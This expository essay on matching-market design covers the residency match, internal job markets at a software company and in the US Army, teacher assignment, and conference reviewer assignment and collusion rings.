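The company's preferred assignment scores $24+6w$, and the one that gives every worker their first choice scores $18+9w$. They tie at $w=2$. The rule chooses the company's preferred assignment when $w$ is below 2 and the workers' when it is above 2. No other assignment scores highest at any weight.

Raising the weight from 0 to 1.9 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 moves Ana and Ben, and the company loses six points. The company could set $w$ to 1, truthfully announce that it takes workers' wishes into account, and still make the same assignment it would make if it ignored them. An auditor who saw only the result could tell whether the weight was above or below 2, but not its value.

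The figure of 2 also depends on the scales, so workers would learn very little from the weight if the company published it without them. If the company scored pairings out of 100, the choice would flip at 20. If a last choice earned no points instead of one, it would flip at 1.5.

If the company gave the weight to the leaders' wishes instead, every leader would get their first choice once that weight was above 2. If it counted both sides equally, the match score alone would decide the assignment, even though the rule looks like an even-handed compromise, because the workers' and leaders' points always add up to 12.

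Workers can also get a worse project by ranking honestly. Suppose $w$ is 1.8. If everyone ranks honestly, the firm-dictated assignment wins by 34.8 to 34.2, and Ana gets Y, her second choice. If she pretends that Y is her last choice, that assignment's total falls to 33 and she gets X, her first choice.

### The dispute over the American residency match

American medical graduates get their first jobs, called *residencies*, through a central clearinghouse now named the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Before it existed, hospitals competed by hiring earlier, and by 1945 they were signing students almost two years before graduation. Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a set date, and hospitals began making offers that students had to answer immediately. In 1952 the clearinghouse replaced these offers with a procedure that matched students and hospitals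 using lists of preferences from both sides. Roth showed in 1984 that this procedure was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing, so the organisers were using it ten years before Gale and Shapley described it.

Few students knew which side the NRMP's procedure favoured. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a history on a blog that is highly critical of the NRMP, recounts that Gale wrote to ask in 1975. Elliott Peranson, the NRMP's mathematical consultant, acknowledged that the procedure gave the hospitals their best stable assignment, but his reply stayed private until 2007. The operators may not always have understood their own system. Peranson told Roth that when he first visited the NRMP's office, it had only recently computerised the match, and "I'm not sure anyone knew what the computer programs really did".

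In the late 1970s Kevin Jon Williams, a medical student, worked through an example in the NRMP's directory with eight students and four hospitals. He found that many of the students would have done better if students, rather than hospitals, had proposed. Williams and his fellow students published the finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981. According to the Sheriff of Sodium, the NRMP responded by removing the example and the detailed description of the procedure from the material it gave students.

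*From the President*, an analysis of the 1986 match, found no support for the complaint that the results favoured hospitals by giving them the residents they wanted more often than they gave students the hospitals they wanted. That comparison can't show which side the procedure favours, because students might do well on average and still miss better places that they would have got by proposing. Finding out requires running the same preference lists again with the other side proposing.

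Williams returned to the subject in *Academic Medicine* in 1995 and accused the NRMP of knowing about the bias since at least 1976. Peranson and Randlett (1995) responded in *The NRMP matching algorithm revisited* by examining whether the procedure still served its purpose and could be improved. Defenders of the match also argued that it had become too complicated for the simple theory to apply. The American Medical Student Association, Ralph Nader's Public Citizen Health Research Group and the student section of the American Medical Association called for a new procedure or more accurate advice to applicants. That autumn the NRMP's board commissioned a new design from Roth and Peranson.

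### What the redesign changed

The defenders were right that the real match was more complicated. Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, list four complications: couples who want jobs near each other, applicants who need a first-year post to go with a second-year one, hospital programmes that pass unfilled places to other programmes, and programmes that want an even number of residents. About 4% of applicants took part as couples.

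Even one couple can make a stable assignment impossible. Suppose two married doctors will come only if North Hospital hires the husband and South Hospital hires the wife. A single doctor would take either job but prefers North. North prefers the husband to the single doctor, but South prefers the single doctor to the wife. If the couple has both jobs, South drops the wife for the single doctor and the couple leaves. North now has a vacancy, so the single doctor moves there. South is then empty, so the couple can return, and North drops the single doctor for the husband, which restores the first assignment and starts the cycle again. Two engineers who will only join a project together could cause the same problem inside a company.

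Roth and Peranson's procedure lets applicants propose and fixes such problems as they arise. It adds single applicants one at a time, then couples. When one member of a couple loses a place, the other gives up theirs, and the procedure reconsiders applicants whom the programme with the new vacancy had turned away. In tests on past lists, it found a stable assignment every time.

They then ran the old and new procedures on the lists that applicants and hospitals had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Fewer than one applicant in a thousand would have received a different job. In 1995 the change would have affected 14 of 22,937 applicants, all of whom did better when applicants proposed. In 1996 it would have affected 21 of 24,749, of whom 12 did better and 9 did worse. In the simple theory, no applicant should do worse, but the complications can set off chains of displacement. Thoracic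 surgery had a separate match without these complications, where over five years the change would have helped four applicants and hurt four programmes.

Opportunities for manipulation were just as rare. Roth and Peranson shortened every applicant's list by removing the job they had received and everything ranked below it. They then restored the lists of applicants who had gained nothing, and repeated this until the number of applicants with shortened lists stopped falling. Under the old procedure, at most 22 applicants in any of the five years could have gained by shortening their lists.

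Peranson had worked on the old procedure and the NRMP paid for the study, so a sceptic might want to see another comparison. The San Francisco Match, a separate clearinghouse used by ophthalmologists, had already made a similar one after Williams's 1995 article. The Sheriff of Sodium reports that the San Francisco Match also found few students at a disadvantage, but still switched to having applicants propose.

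The NRMP's board voted for the new procedure in May 1997 and first used it in 1998. The board acted partly because the change would matter a lot to the few people it affected. A hospital may hardly notice whether it gets its seventh or its seventeenth choice of resident, but a resident who wanted Seattle will certainly notice being sent to Miami.

Some researchers still describe the match as biased towards hospitals, for example in *Comparison of Program-centric vs Student-centric National Resident Matching Algorithms*. *Analysis of the medical residency matching algorithm to validate and improve equity* supports this view with a statistical analysis of the 2021 match, which found that hospitals' rankings of students predicted who matched, but students' rankings of hospitals did not. This is weak evidence about the procedure, because popular hospitals have more applicants than places, so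 their rankings matter a great deal whichever side proposes. If the 2021 match resembled the earlier ones, switching the proposing side would have changed so few results that the analysis would have looked almost the same.

The change also did not address pay. In 2002 three former residents sued, claiming that the match was a conspiracy to hold down wages. Roth cites a comparison that found no difference in pay between medical specialties with and without a match, and in 2004 Congress passed a law that protects the match from such claims. Workers can still dispute the terms of their jobs even when the assignment procedure favours them.

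### Why the difference was so small

Ana, Ben and Cai go from their first choices to their last when the leaders propose instead of them, but the same change would have given almost no doctors a different match. One reason is that doctors agree to some extent about which hospitals are desirable, and hospitals agree to some extent about which doctors are. If all three workers preferred X to Y to Z and all three leaders preferred Ana to Ben to Cai, the only stable assignment would be Ana-X, Ben-Y, Cai-Z, and both versions of deferred acceptance would find it. Doctors and hospitals are closer to this case than to the original example.

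Short lists also reduce the effect of which side proposes. Suppose each worker has interviewed for only their two favourite projects and can't list the third. With the leaders proposing, each worker then gets their second choice instead of their last. Roth and Peranson measured this effect by simulating large markets with random preferences. In a market of 1,000 applicants and 1,000 jobs where each side ranked everyone on the other, which side proposed changed the result for more than 90% of applicants. With more than 10,000 applicants who ranked 15 jobs each, a realistic number for doctors, the figure fell below 0.1%. In a small market of about 100 jobs with lists of ten, it was around 2%.

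The differences were about as small as in the real lists when the researchers ran simulations in which they knew everyone's true preferences. This answers the objection that applicants might have misreported their preferences on the real lists so skilfully that no opportunities were left to find.

An imbalance between the numbers of workers and projects can matter more than who proposes. Suppose a fourth worker, Dov, joins the example and ranks the projects X, Y, Z. The leaders of X and Y both rank Dov just ahead of Ana, and Z's leader ranks him last. When the workers propose, X's leader takes Dov over Ana. Ana then moves on to Y and displaces Ben, Ben moves on to Z and displaces Cai, and Cai moves on to X and displaces Dov. Dov then applies to Y, which sets off a second round of displacements. Dov ends up with no project, and Ana, Ben and Cai get their last choices, as they would have if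 the leaders had proposed.

In theory, the side of a matching market with even slightly fewer people has a marked advantage. *The Competition for Partners in Matching Markets* (2020) argues that this happens only in densely connected markets, where people have many potential partners and everyone on the smaller side finds a match. It argues that most real markets are too sparse for such a large effect, and that agreement about who is desirable weakens it further.

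However, a market can become more densely connected. According to *Improving Residency Matching Through Computational Optimization*, residency applicants are applying to more and more programmes, and programmes are interviewing more applicants. A department where every leader knows every worker may be more densely connected than the national market for doctors, so the residency figures are a poor guide to it. Its managers can measure how much it matters which side proposes by running deferred acceptance twice on the same rankings, once with each side proposing, and counting the people whose assignments change.

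## What firms and workers gained and lost in internal job markets

Cowgill and colleagues made this comparison for the software company's market and found the same averages whichever side proposed. Both results differed much more from the assignment the company's executives would have preferred than from each other.

Before the market opened, administrators assigned each employee to a team indefinitely. Promotions brought more pay but the same work, and after a few years people wanted a change. The company then gave every position on the market a fixed term, a year on average. When the term ended, even successful workers went back on the market and could usually keep their job only by matching with it again. The study covers 318 workers and 517 managers in seven submarkets. In an anonymous survey during the early rounds, 72% of the workers and 90% of the managers said their rankings reflected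 their true preferences.

Cowgill and colleagues used these rankings and the company's match scores to work out who would have gone where under other rules.

| Rule | Average match score | Workers' average rank for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-dictated assignment | 0.80 | 3.33 |
| Deferred acceptance, workers propose | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| Deferred acceptance, managers propose | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| Workers choose in random order | 0.63 | 1.15 |
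| Managers choose in random order | 0.63 | 1.95 |
| Random assignment | 0.60 | 3.36 |
| Lowest possible total score | 0.38 | 3.53 |

By the company's own measure, the assignment dictated by the firm is 33% better than a random one, while the one produced by deferred acceptance is only 5% better. That gap would be hard to close by hiring better people, because fewer than a fifth of the workers were far enough above average to close it.

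Workers, however, liked the firm-dictated assignment no better than a random one. The ranks in the table look close together because most people listed only a few jobs, and a worker who listed two but got a different one is counted as getting their third choice. Percentiles, where lower is better, show the difference more clearly. Switching from deferred acceptance to the firm-dictated assignment would move the average worker from the 3rd percentile of their list to the 44th, and the average manager from the 17th to the 50th. Cowgill and colleagues put the overall difference at about 38 percentiles.

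Harvard Business Review's *A Better Way to Manage Internal Talent Markets* (2026) reports this as employees ranking their matches "38% more valuable personally". That is a different claim, because percentiles in a ranking show which of two jobs someone prefers but not how much more they value it.

Under the firm-dictated assignment, 88% of people would have ended up with a partner they had tied for last place, compared with 6% under deferred acceptance. The rankings can't show how unhappy they would have been, because participants ranked only about a tenth of their options and the other nine tenths tied for last. Some of those jobs would have been dreadful for the worker, but the worker may never have looked at others.

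### What workers wanted instead

The icons that showed workers the company's match scores had little visible effect on their choices. Each worker had about 44 jobs to choose from, so the average job had a 2.3% chance of being a given worker's first choice. That chance rose by only about a quarter of a percentage point when the job's match score was one standard deviation higher. If the icons did persuade a few workers, workers' own preferences were even further from the company's than the results suggest.

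Skills that workers wanted to improve had more influence on their choices. Workers could mark these skills in their profiles, and they mostly marked ones they did not yet perform well. When a job description had one standard deviation more of a worker's marked skills, that worker was about half a percentage point more likely to make the job their first choice. The match score instead favoured jobs that used skills people already had.

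About 90% of the skills that workers wanted to develop, such as programming languages and spreadsheet analysis, were useful to other employers too (a later section of the study puts the figure at 85%). This gives a company a reason to be reluctant to teach them. If it puts an employee on the analytics team, it pays for her slow first months in Python, and a competitor can then hire her. Economists have long argued that employers provide too little training of this kind because workers take the benefit with them to their next job.

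Another explanation, from Harvard Business Review, is that employees often lacked clear information about their own strengths and the company's priorities. That may be true elsewhere, but workers at this company could already see from the icons what the executives thought of every match. Better information would not have changed the mind of a worker who understood the icon and wanted to learn Python anyway.

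### Talent hoarding

Even workers who cared only about doing their best work would not have produced the company's preferred assignment. Cowgill and colleagues calculated that if everyone had ranked partners by match score, deferred acceptance would have been 24% better than random, compared with 33% for the assignment the company preferred.

Suppose, for example, that Ines disregards Python and asks for payments, the job she would do best. The head of payments wants her too, so Tomas goes to archive. The company would rather swap them, because Ines is only slightly better than Tomas at payments but much better at archive. Neither Ines nor the head of payments has any reason to consider what archive loses.

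Managers engage in *talent hoarding* when they keep able people from jobs where they would be more useful. They may discourage a good engineer from applying elsewhere, or deny a deserved promotion. Cowgill and colleagues also use the term for competition over new recruits. They point out that workers do something similar when they take the best jobs even though someone else would contribute more there.

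About 40% of workers' pay at the software company depended on performance, half through stock options and half through bonuses for individual results. The stock options gave people a stake in the whole company, but an individual bonus rewards a manager for getting Ines regardless of the effect on archive.

The company's score was higher when strong workers were spread out, since a strong manager's project will often succeed without one. There is less evidence that the market concentrated them with strong managers. Cowgill and colleagues found that the average gap in quality between each worker and manager was 0.63 under deferred acceptance, 0.67 under the firm-dictated assignment and 0.69 at random. The estimates have standard errors of 0.06 to 0.09, so the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Workers' interest in new skills is the better-supported explanation for what the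 company lost.

Fixed terms limit one kind of hoarding, because a manager has to win a worker again when each term ends. They don't stop a popular manager from attracting one strong worker after another. Harvard Business Review suggests capping how many top performers a manager can hire, or how many can apply to one team. A cap would help archive get Ines, but it would also close a job to her because she is good at her work.

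### When it pays to ignore preferences

A company that ignores people's wishes may lose some of them. Cowgill and colleagues model this by assuming that a match produces nothing if either the worker or the manager quits. In the simplest version, people's preferences have nothing to do with the company's scores, so deferred acceptance produces an average assignment. Dictating is then at least as good for the company when

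$$\frac{V_{FD}}{\bar V}\;\ge\;\frac{R_{DA}}{\bar R}$$

Here $V_{FD}$ is the value of the firm-dictated assignment if everyone stays, and $\bar V$ is the average value of all possible assignments. $R_{DA}$ is the share of matches that survive under deferred acceptance, and $\bar R$ is the share that survive when the company ignores preferences. The left side measures how much the company gains by choosing the assignment, and the right side measures how much retention improves when it lets workers choose.

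If everyone is equally productive in every job, the left side is 1 and the company may as well let people choose. Good jobs at other companies raise the right side, because more people will quit over a poor match. That may be why Google, despite its reputation as an excellent employer, opened an internal market in 2014, when software engineers were in demand.

At the software company, deferred acceptance did slightly better than the average assignment. It scored 0.63, compared with 0.80 when the firm dictated assignments, so letting people choose would have to raise retention by about 27% to make up the difference. If 75% of matches would survive under dictation, about 95% would have to survive under deferred acceptance. If more than 79% would survive under dictation, deferred acceptance could not catch up even if nobody quit.

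This calculation undervalues the market because it counts only the lost work when someone quits. If dictating keeps 85% of matches and deferred acceptance keeps 95%, dictating is worth 0.68 per position and deferred acceptance about 0.60 before replacement costs. But dictating also causes ten more quits per hundred positions. If each replacement costs 0.8, as much as an average well-matched worker contributes, the two methods come out almost even. The company adopted the market partly because it worried about replacement costs. The formula also leaves out the possibility that unhappy workers who stay may make less effort or share less of what they know.

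### What the company's score can't show

The firm-dictated assignment was bound to have the highest match score, since the computer chose it to maximise that score. But any score contains errors, and a procedure that looks for the highest scores will tend to pick pairs that the company has overrated, so the true gain from dictating is probably below 33%. In simulations, Cowgill and colleagues found that dictating still had a detectable advantage if the score's correlation with true value was at least 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The advantage disappeared as the correlation approached zero.

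The researchers did not build the score and could not examine all the data behind it, but they checked it against later assessments of workers' skills. When a pairing's score was one standard deviation higher, the share of required skills that the worker performed competently was 30 percentage points higher. This is reassuring, but not very surprising for a score based on skill profiles. The check does not measure how much more money the company would have made.

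The score also gave little weight to training, even though skills that Ines learns this year might be useful to the company next year. Cowgill and colleagues claim only that the score captures what the executives wanted, and take no position on whether the low weight on training was a mistake. A 27% advantage on that score is a good estimate of what the executives gave up, but a poor guide to whether the company and its workers together would have been better off.

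### The US Army's randomised trial

Cowgill and colleagues could compare rankings under different rules, but they could not observe who would have quit under an assignment that never happened. The US Army tried two methods at the same time. Its officers find their next jobs through an online marketplace, where officers rank jobs and units rank officers. Davis, Greenberg and Jones (2023), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance*, studied a trial with 9,577 officers in 115 separate markets, such as one for infantry captains and another for logistics majors. A random draw decided which markets would use deferred acceptance, with the officers proposing.

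In the other markets, *career managers*, officers who usually spend two or three years in the personnel department, made the matches by hand. They considered both sides' rankings and tried to honour cases where an officer and a unit had ranked each other first. The trial therefore compares an algorithm with people who were already trying to satisfy both sides, not with a firm that assigns workers as it likes. Career managers also kept some control in the algorithm's markets, where they first placed officers with special circumstances, such as a spouse in the Army, and afterwards changed the matches of 5% to 10% of officers.

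With the algorithm, career managers made 35% fewer changes per officer (0.89 instead of 1.38) and finished more than three days sooner. The share of officers who preferred a different job, in a unit that also preferred them to the person it got, fell from 9.6% to 6.4%. It would have been zero if everyone had followed the algorithm exactly. Among officers who got a job they had ranked, the average rank improved from 7.9 to 6.6, but officers did not report being noticeably more satisfied.

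In the first year after the move, 6.6% of officers in the career managers' markets left the Army. Deferred acceptance reduced this by 1.1 percentage points. If the algorithm had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance 2.5% of the time, or 15% after correcting for the several retention measures tested. After two years the difference was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Deferred acceptance had no detectable effect on average performance ratings or promotions.

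The Army's 1.1-point fall in attrition amounts to a rise of a little over 1% in first-year retention, compared with 27% at the software company. The Army could not have matched that figure, because keeping every officer would have raised retention by only 7%. But there was no sign that the Army gave up any performance, so even a small gain in retention was worthwhile. The Army later adopted deferred acceptance for all these markets.

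Just over half of the career managers were new to the job, and the benefits were larger in their markets. There, deferred acceptance raised first-year retention by 1.9 points and promotions by 2.9 points, and matches were ready six and a half days sooner. Officers whose career managers were experienced saw no such gains. Managers' experience was not randomized, so the two groups of markets may have differed in other ways, but it is plausible that an algorithm helps most when it replaces someone who is still learning the job.

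### Private deals between officers and units

About 46% of officers in both kinds of market ended up with a unit they had ranked first and that had ranked them first. These matches could reflect mutual fit or private deals. To test for deals, Davis and colleagues looked at units that had advertised several identical jobs. An officer who wants one of these jobs has no reason to prefer a particular listing, but has to rank one first. If officers had chosen among the identical listings at random, fewer than half would have picked one for which the unit had ranked them first. More than 90% did, which is hard to explain unless the officers and units had agreed on the listing beforehand.

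Deferred acceptance is supposed to make such deals pointless, because officers who propose can't gain by lying about their preferences. But this holds only if the units' rankings don't depend on what officers tell them. Suppose three officers all value job A at 10, job B at 8 and job C at 0. The units offering A and C rank the officers at random, but B's commander prefers anyone who ranks B first. If all three officers are honest, each has an equal chance of getting each job, for an average value of 6. If one instead promises to rank B first, that officer is certain to get B, which is worth 8.

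In a survey after the trial, about 31% of officers said their stated first choice was not their real one, and the algorithm did not clearly change that share. The Army later asked everyone to agree not to demand each other's rankings, but pairs who ranked each other first became even more common. Deferred acceptance improved retention more in markets where units ranked fewer officers and deals were presumably harder to arrange. In those markets, the gain lasted two years.

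These deals also make the rankings less useful as evidence. An auditor who sees an officer get their stated first choice might conclude that the matchmaker served them well, when the officer had settled for listing a safe second choice first. The same could happen in a company, where Ines may know the head of analytics and will have to keep working with the managers she turns down.

### Teachers and the people they teach

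How a school district assigns teachers also affects children, who have no say in it. Laverde, Mykerezi and colleagues (2025), in *Gains from Alternative Assignment?*, studied a large urban district in the American Midwest where teachers apply for vacancies and principals choose whom to interview and rank. They estimated how much pupils' test scores would rise if the district moved teachers to different classrooms.

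Nobody has seen how a teacher would do in a school where they have never worked, and teachers may choose schools for reasons related to how well they teach there. Laverde and colleagues used driving time to separate teachers' preferences for schools from their performance in them. Teachers are more likely to apply to schools near their homes, but a short drive shouldn't by itself make them better at teaching. Principals' decisions about whom to interview did not depend on driving time, which supports this assumption.

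The first version of the study found that teachers differed mainly in how well they taught pupils in general. How well a teacher suited particular pupils mattered one ninth as much. Reassigning teachers could raise average scores by 8% of a standard deviation, or by 7% if no assigned teacher could be made worse off. Most of the gain would come from giving the best teachers larger classes.

A revised version, *Match Effects and the Gains from Alternative Job Assignments* (Laverde, Mykerezi and colleagues, 2026), reaches a different conclusion about the cause, finding that suitability matters about as much as general ability. It puts the possible gain in maths at 19% of a standard deviation, falling to 15% if no teacher may be worse off, and to 13% if the district must also keep the same teachers. Laverde and colleagues estimate that even the 13% gain would add about $7,300 to the average pupil's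 lifetime earnings, valued at age 12.

Such a large change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers. In both versions, though, the district could get most of the gain without making teachers worse off. This is encouraging for the software company, where Cowgill and colleagues compared only two extremes. A company that chose the assignment with the highest total score among those its workers would accept might keep much of the benefit of dictating.

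The calculation assumes that the district knows how well each teacher would do with different pupils, which it would have to learn. It also ignores the trouble of moving, although teachers showed a strong preference for staying where they were. A teacher who slightly prefers the new school counts as no worse off, but may not think the move worthwhile.

In the revised study, teachers were on balance somewhat averse to the jobs that suited their abilities best. Those who were especially effective with Black or Hispanic pupils did tend to prefer schools with more of those pupils. But teachers who were relatively better with pupils below the proficiency standard tended to prefer schools where more pupils had already reached it.

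The choice of objective also determines how the gains are divided among pupils. If the district maximises the average score, every group benefits, but white pupils and those who already do well benefit most, so the gaps widen. If it maximises the share of pupils who reach the proficiency standard, white pupils and other pupils make similar gains, and the average score rises almost as much. An administrator could describe either policy as assigning teachers to help children learn.

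### Bargaining power and the company's objective

*How to Design an Internal Talent Marketplace* (Cowgill, Davis and colleagues, 2023) recommended internal markets as a way to improve engagement and retention when employers were worried about losing staff. A 2026 Harvard Business Review article, based on the same researchers' study, suggests that companies should now consider giving managers more say, because the labour market is weaker and firms care more about efficiency.

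This advice follows from the model, in which workers' happiness affects the company's payoff only through the chance that they will quit. If other employers stop hiring, Ines is less likely to leave over a bad assignment, so the company can send her to archive at less risk. Her abilities and her wish to learn Python are unchanged, but her wishes get less weight because she has less bargaining power. *HR's New Role* (Cappelli and Nehmeh, 2024) describes the same pattern across American personnel departments, which squeezed pay, benefits and training for decades when workers were plentiful and turned to keeping them when they became scarce.

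The 33% gain comes from an assignment that maximises the executives' score, but team managers have their own aims. When Cowgill and colleagues simulated letting managers choose workers in random order, the average match score was 0.63, the same as under deferred acceptance, but the average rank workers gave their assigned job worsened from 1.17 to 1.95. A company that sought the 33% gain by letting team managers choose could make its workers less happy and gain nothing by its own measure.

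Harvard Business Review also suggests a compromise in which workers state their preferences and the company influences or overrides the result. For example, the company can offer extra holiday to strong candidates who accept a job it wants them to fill. Ines would then at least get extra holiday for going to archive, and would know the company was asking for a favour.

A company could instead give workers' preferences less weight in its assignment rule. Employees would still fill in the same profiles and rank the same jobs, and unless the company told them about the change, they could discover it only from which jobs people were assigned.

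## How conferences assign reviewers, and whom the assignments serve

People who reviewed for the 2026 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, can look up how much weight the matchmaker gave to their wishes, which employees often can't do. AAAI had 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers, and in the first round each paper needed a senior committee member and three other reviewers. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula that turned bids into scores and the rule that turned scores into assignments.

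### From text and bids to a score

The software first estimates how much each reviewer knows about each paper. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) describe the usual method in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*. A neural network named SPECTER turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for papers that cite each other. The software compares the submission's list with those of the reviewer's recent papers, by default the last ten, and uses the average or highest similarity as a text score between 0 and 1.

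Reviewers also browse the submissions and place *bids* to show how willing they are to review each one. AAAI raised the text score to a power that depended on the bid. A text score of 0.6 changes as follows.

| Bid | Power | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| No bid | 1 | 0.60 |
| Not willing | 20 | 0.00004 |

An eager reviewer with a text score of 0.6 therefore ranks above one with a score of 0.85 who didn't bid. Before the second round, Cui and colleagues noticed that the text score didn't fully capture a paper's subject area, so they based 30% of the score on the subject areas listed for papers and reviewers.

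The final scores go into the classical assignment rule, which in full is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x}\quad & \sum_{p}\sum_{r} S_{p,r}\,x_{p,r}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{r} x_{p,r}=\ell_p \quad\text{for every paper } p,\\
& \sum_{p} x_{p,r}\le u_r \quad\text{for every reviewer } r,\\
& x_{p,r}=0 \quad\text{for every pair with a conflict of interest},\\
& 0\le x_{p,r}\le 1.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\ell_p$ is the number of reviews that paper $p$ needs and $u_r$ is the most papers that reviewer $r$ can take. This is a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly even with millions of pairs. The last line allows fractions, but the structure of the other constraints guarantees a best solution in whole numbers, where each reviewer is either assigned a paper or not. AAAI used this rule in 2025.

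### What authors, reviewers and organisers want

Authors want their papers accepted, and most want reviewers who can understand the work. These wishes can conflict because experts are also the most likely to find mistakes. Reviewers want a manageable number of papers that interest them. Organisers want to accept the best papers, finish on time and keep the trust of the authors they reject.

Bids can help all of them. In a letter to its members, AAAI (2026) describes bidding as a way to find reviewers with relevant expertise and a genuine interest in the topic. Bids also strongly affect who reviews what. Of the 16,010 people who bid positively on at least one paper for the 2026 conference, more than half received only papers they had bid on.

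Authors have no equivalent of a bid. The formula includes reviewers' reading preferences, but it reflects authors' interest in a competent review only through the text score. Many reviewers are also authors, though, and can use their bids to serve their interests in both roles. They give up nothing by bidding, and the software can't check whether a reviewer who asks for a paper is curious about the subject or hopes to trade favourable reviews with its author.

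### Protecting the worst-off paper

The total score describes the conference as a whole, but an author usually cares about one paper. In *PeerReview4All*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018) show how poorly the total can reflect a single paper's assignment, using an example with three papers that each need one review and three reviewers who can each take one paper.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
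|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Paper B | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Paper C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The highest possible total is 1.5. The rule can reach it by giving A to reviewer 1, C to reviewer 3 and B to reviewer 2, who knows nothing about B. Swapping A and B between reviewers 1 and 2 gives the same total, so chance or a detail of the software decides which paper gets the useless review. If reviewer 1 keeps A, reviewer 2 takes C and reviewer 3 takes B, the total falls only to 1.45, and every paper has a reviewer who scores at least 0.2.

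*Max-min fairness* prefers the second assignment. It judges an assignment $A$ by its worst-off paper,

$$\Gamma(A)=\min_{p}\sum_{r\in R_A(p)}S_{p,r},$$

where $R_A(p)$ is the set of reviewers who get paper $p$, and it looks for the assignment with the highest $\Gamma$. This is the egalitarian welfare function again, with papers in place of people.

Finding the best assignment by this standard is *NP-hard*, so no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly for a large conference. PeerReview4All finds an approximate answer by starting with no permitted pairs and adding them one at a time, highest score first, until every paper can have a reviewer. In the example, it adds reviewer 1's three pairs, then reviewer 3's. Reviewer 2 still has nothing to review, so it adds reviewer 2's pair with C. A complete assignment is now possible, and the method stops before it permits reviewer 2 to review A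 or B. The classical rule instead permits every pair from the start.

When papers need several reviews, the method tries one plan that first finds a single strong reviewer for every paper and then fills the other places, another that first finds two, and so on. The method keeps the plan whose worst-off paper does best, fixes that paper's reviewers and repeats the process with the remaining papers. If each paper gets three reviews, the worst-off paper is guaranteed to do at least a third as well as the worst-off paper under any other assignment.

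Stelmakh and colleagues expect the main beneficiaries to be unusual and interdisciplinary papers, which few reviewers know how to judge. Paper C's authors would have reason to complain, since their reviewer's score falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Organisers might accept this because Stelmakh and colleagues prove, in two statistical models of how reviewers judge papers, that their method is also close to the best possible at picking out the top papers. The proof assumes that people with higher scores review more accurately, so its value in practice depends on how well the text scores and bids predict accuracy.

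An earlier method tried to be fair to reviewers by protecting the one who was least happy with the papers they received. Stelmakh and colleagues instead gave priority to fairness for papers, partly because reviewers bid in a hurry and without reading much of what they bid on.

### Reviewers who trade favours

In a *collusion ring*, reviewers who are also authors try to get assigned each other's papers and then recommend accepting them. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop people from reviewing papers by friends and colleagues, but they don't apply to strangers. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) documents public messages in which strangers look for reviewing partners for a particular conference. In August 2026, AAAI told its members that it had received evidence of similar pacts and had begun an ethics review.

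Xing and Brian ask why such a pact would hold. A reviewer who has received a partner's paper gains nothing by praising it, because the partner decides separately what to write in return. Praise also takes effort and carries a risk of punishment. If the two never deal with each other again, both do better by reviewing honestly, however much each wants a publication. Strangers should foresee this and not make a pact. Xing and Brian conclude that the chance to punish cheats sustains the pacts. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, another deadline arrives within months, and a group can remember who cheated.

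They then simulated a conference that accepted a quarter of its 6,000 submissions. A pact between two people raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers, which would have filled nearly 5% of the 1,500 places. The average quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002, on a scale where the standard deviation across submissions is 1, because the papers that got in were about as good as the ones they replaced. An organiser who watched only average quality would therefore miss the harm to the 70 sets of authors who lost a publication.

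Another simulation, *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed the effects of collusion from bids to scores. A language model played 140 reviewers, with profiles based on real researchers, at a conference with 100 invented papers. The team ran the conference with everyone honest and again with 18 or 47 colluders in small rings, keeping the papers, reviewers and assignment rule the same. When everyone was honest, 28% to 30% of the targeted papers went to at least one of the reviewers who colluded over them in the other runs, because they worked on similar subjects. With collusion, the share rose to between 72% and 77%.

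Colluders assigned a partner's paper scored it about 2 points higher on a ten-point scale than its honest reviewers did, which raised the paper's average by almost 0.9 points. The average review score across the conference rose from 4.34 to 4.47 with 18 colluders and to 4.72 with 47. About 23 of the 30 papers that an independent grader had rated highest were still in the top 30 based on the reviews.

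Real rings may get fewer of the papers they want than in this simulation, where the text score could add at most 1 point to a pairing and the strongest bid added 4. Bids therefore determined almost all of the assignments, whereas AAAI's formula gives expertise more weight. Still, in both simulations the harm fell on particular papers and hardly showed in conference-wide averages.

### Why bids don't identify colluders

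Organisers have every reviewer's bids, so they could search them for suspicious groups. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on real bids from a 2021 conference on autonomous agents and on artificial bids for about 2,400 real computer science papers. They changed some reviewers' bids to create rings of different sizes, then ran several established fraud-detection programs.

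When ten colluders all bid on all of each other's papers, the best program's list overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average, though such a ring should be conspicuous. The overlap is the number of correct names divided by the number of names on either list, so a program that named ten people and got five right would score 33%. Rings that no program detected could still review up to 30% of each other's papers in the first dataset and up to 24% in the second.

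Colluding reviewers are hard to detect because honest specialists also bid on each other's work. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one program caught 16 of the 18 colluders, but it flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers in all. When they ran it on the honest version of the same conference, in which those 18 people had done nothing wrong, it flagged 17 of them. Stricter settings gave fewer false alarms but missed most of the colluders.

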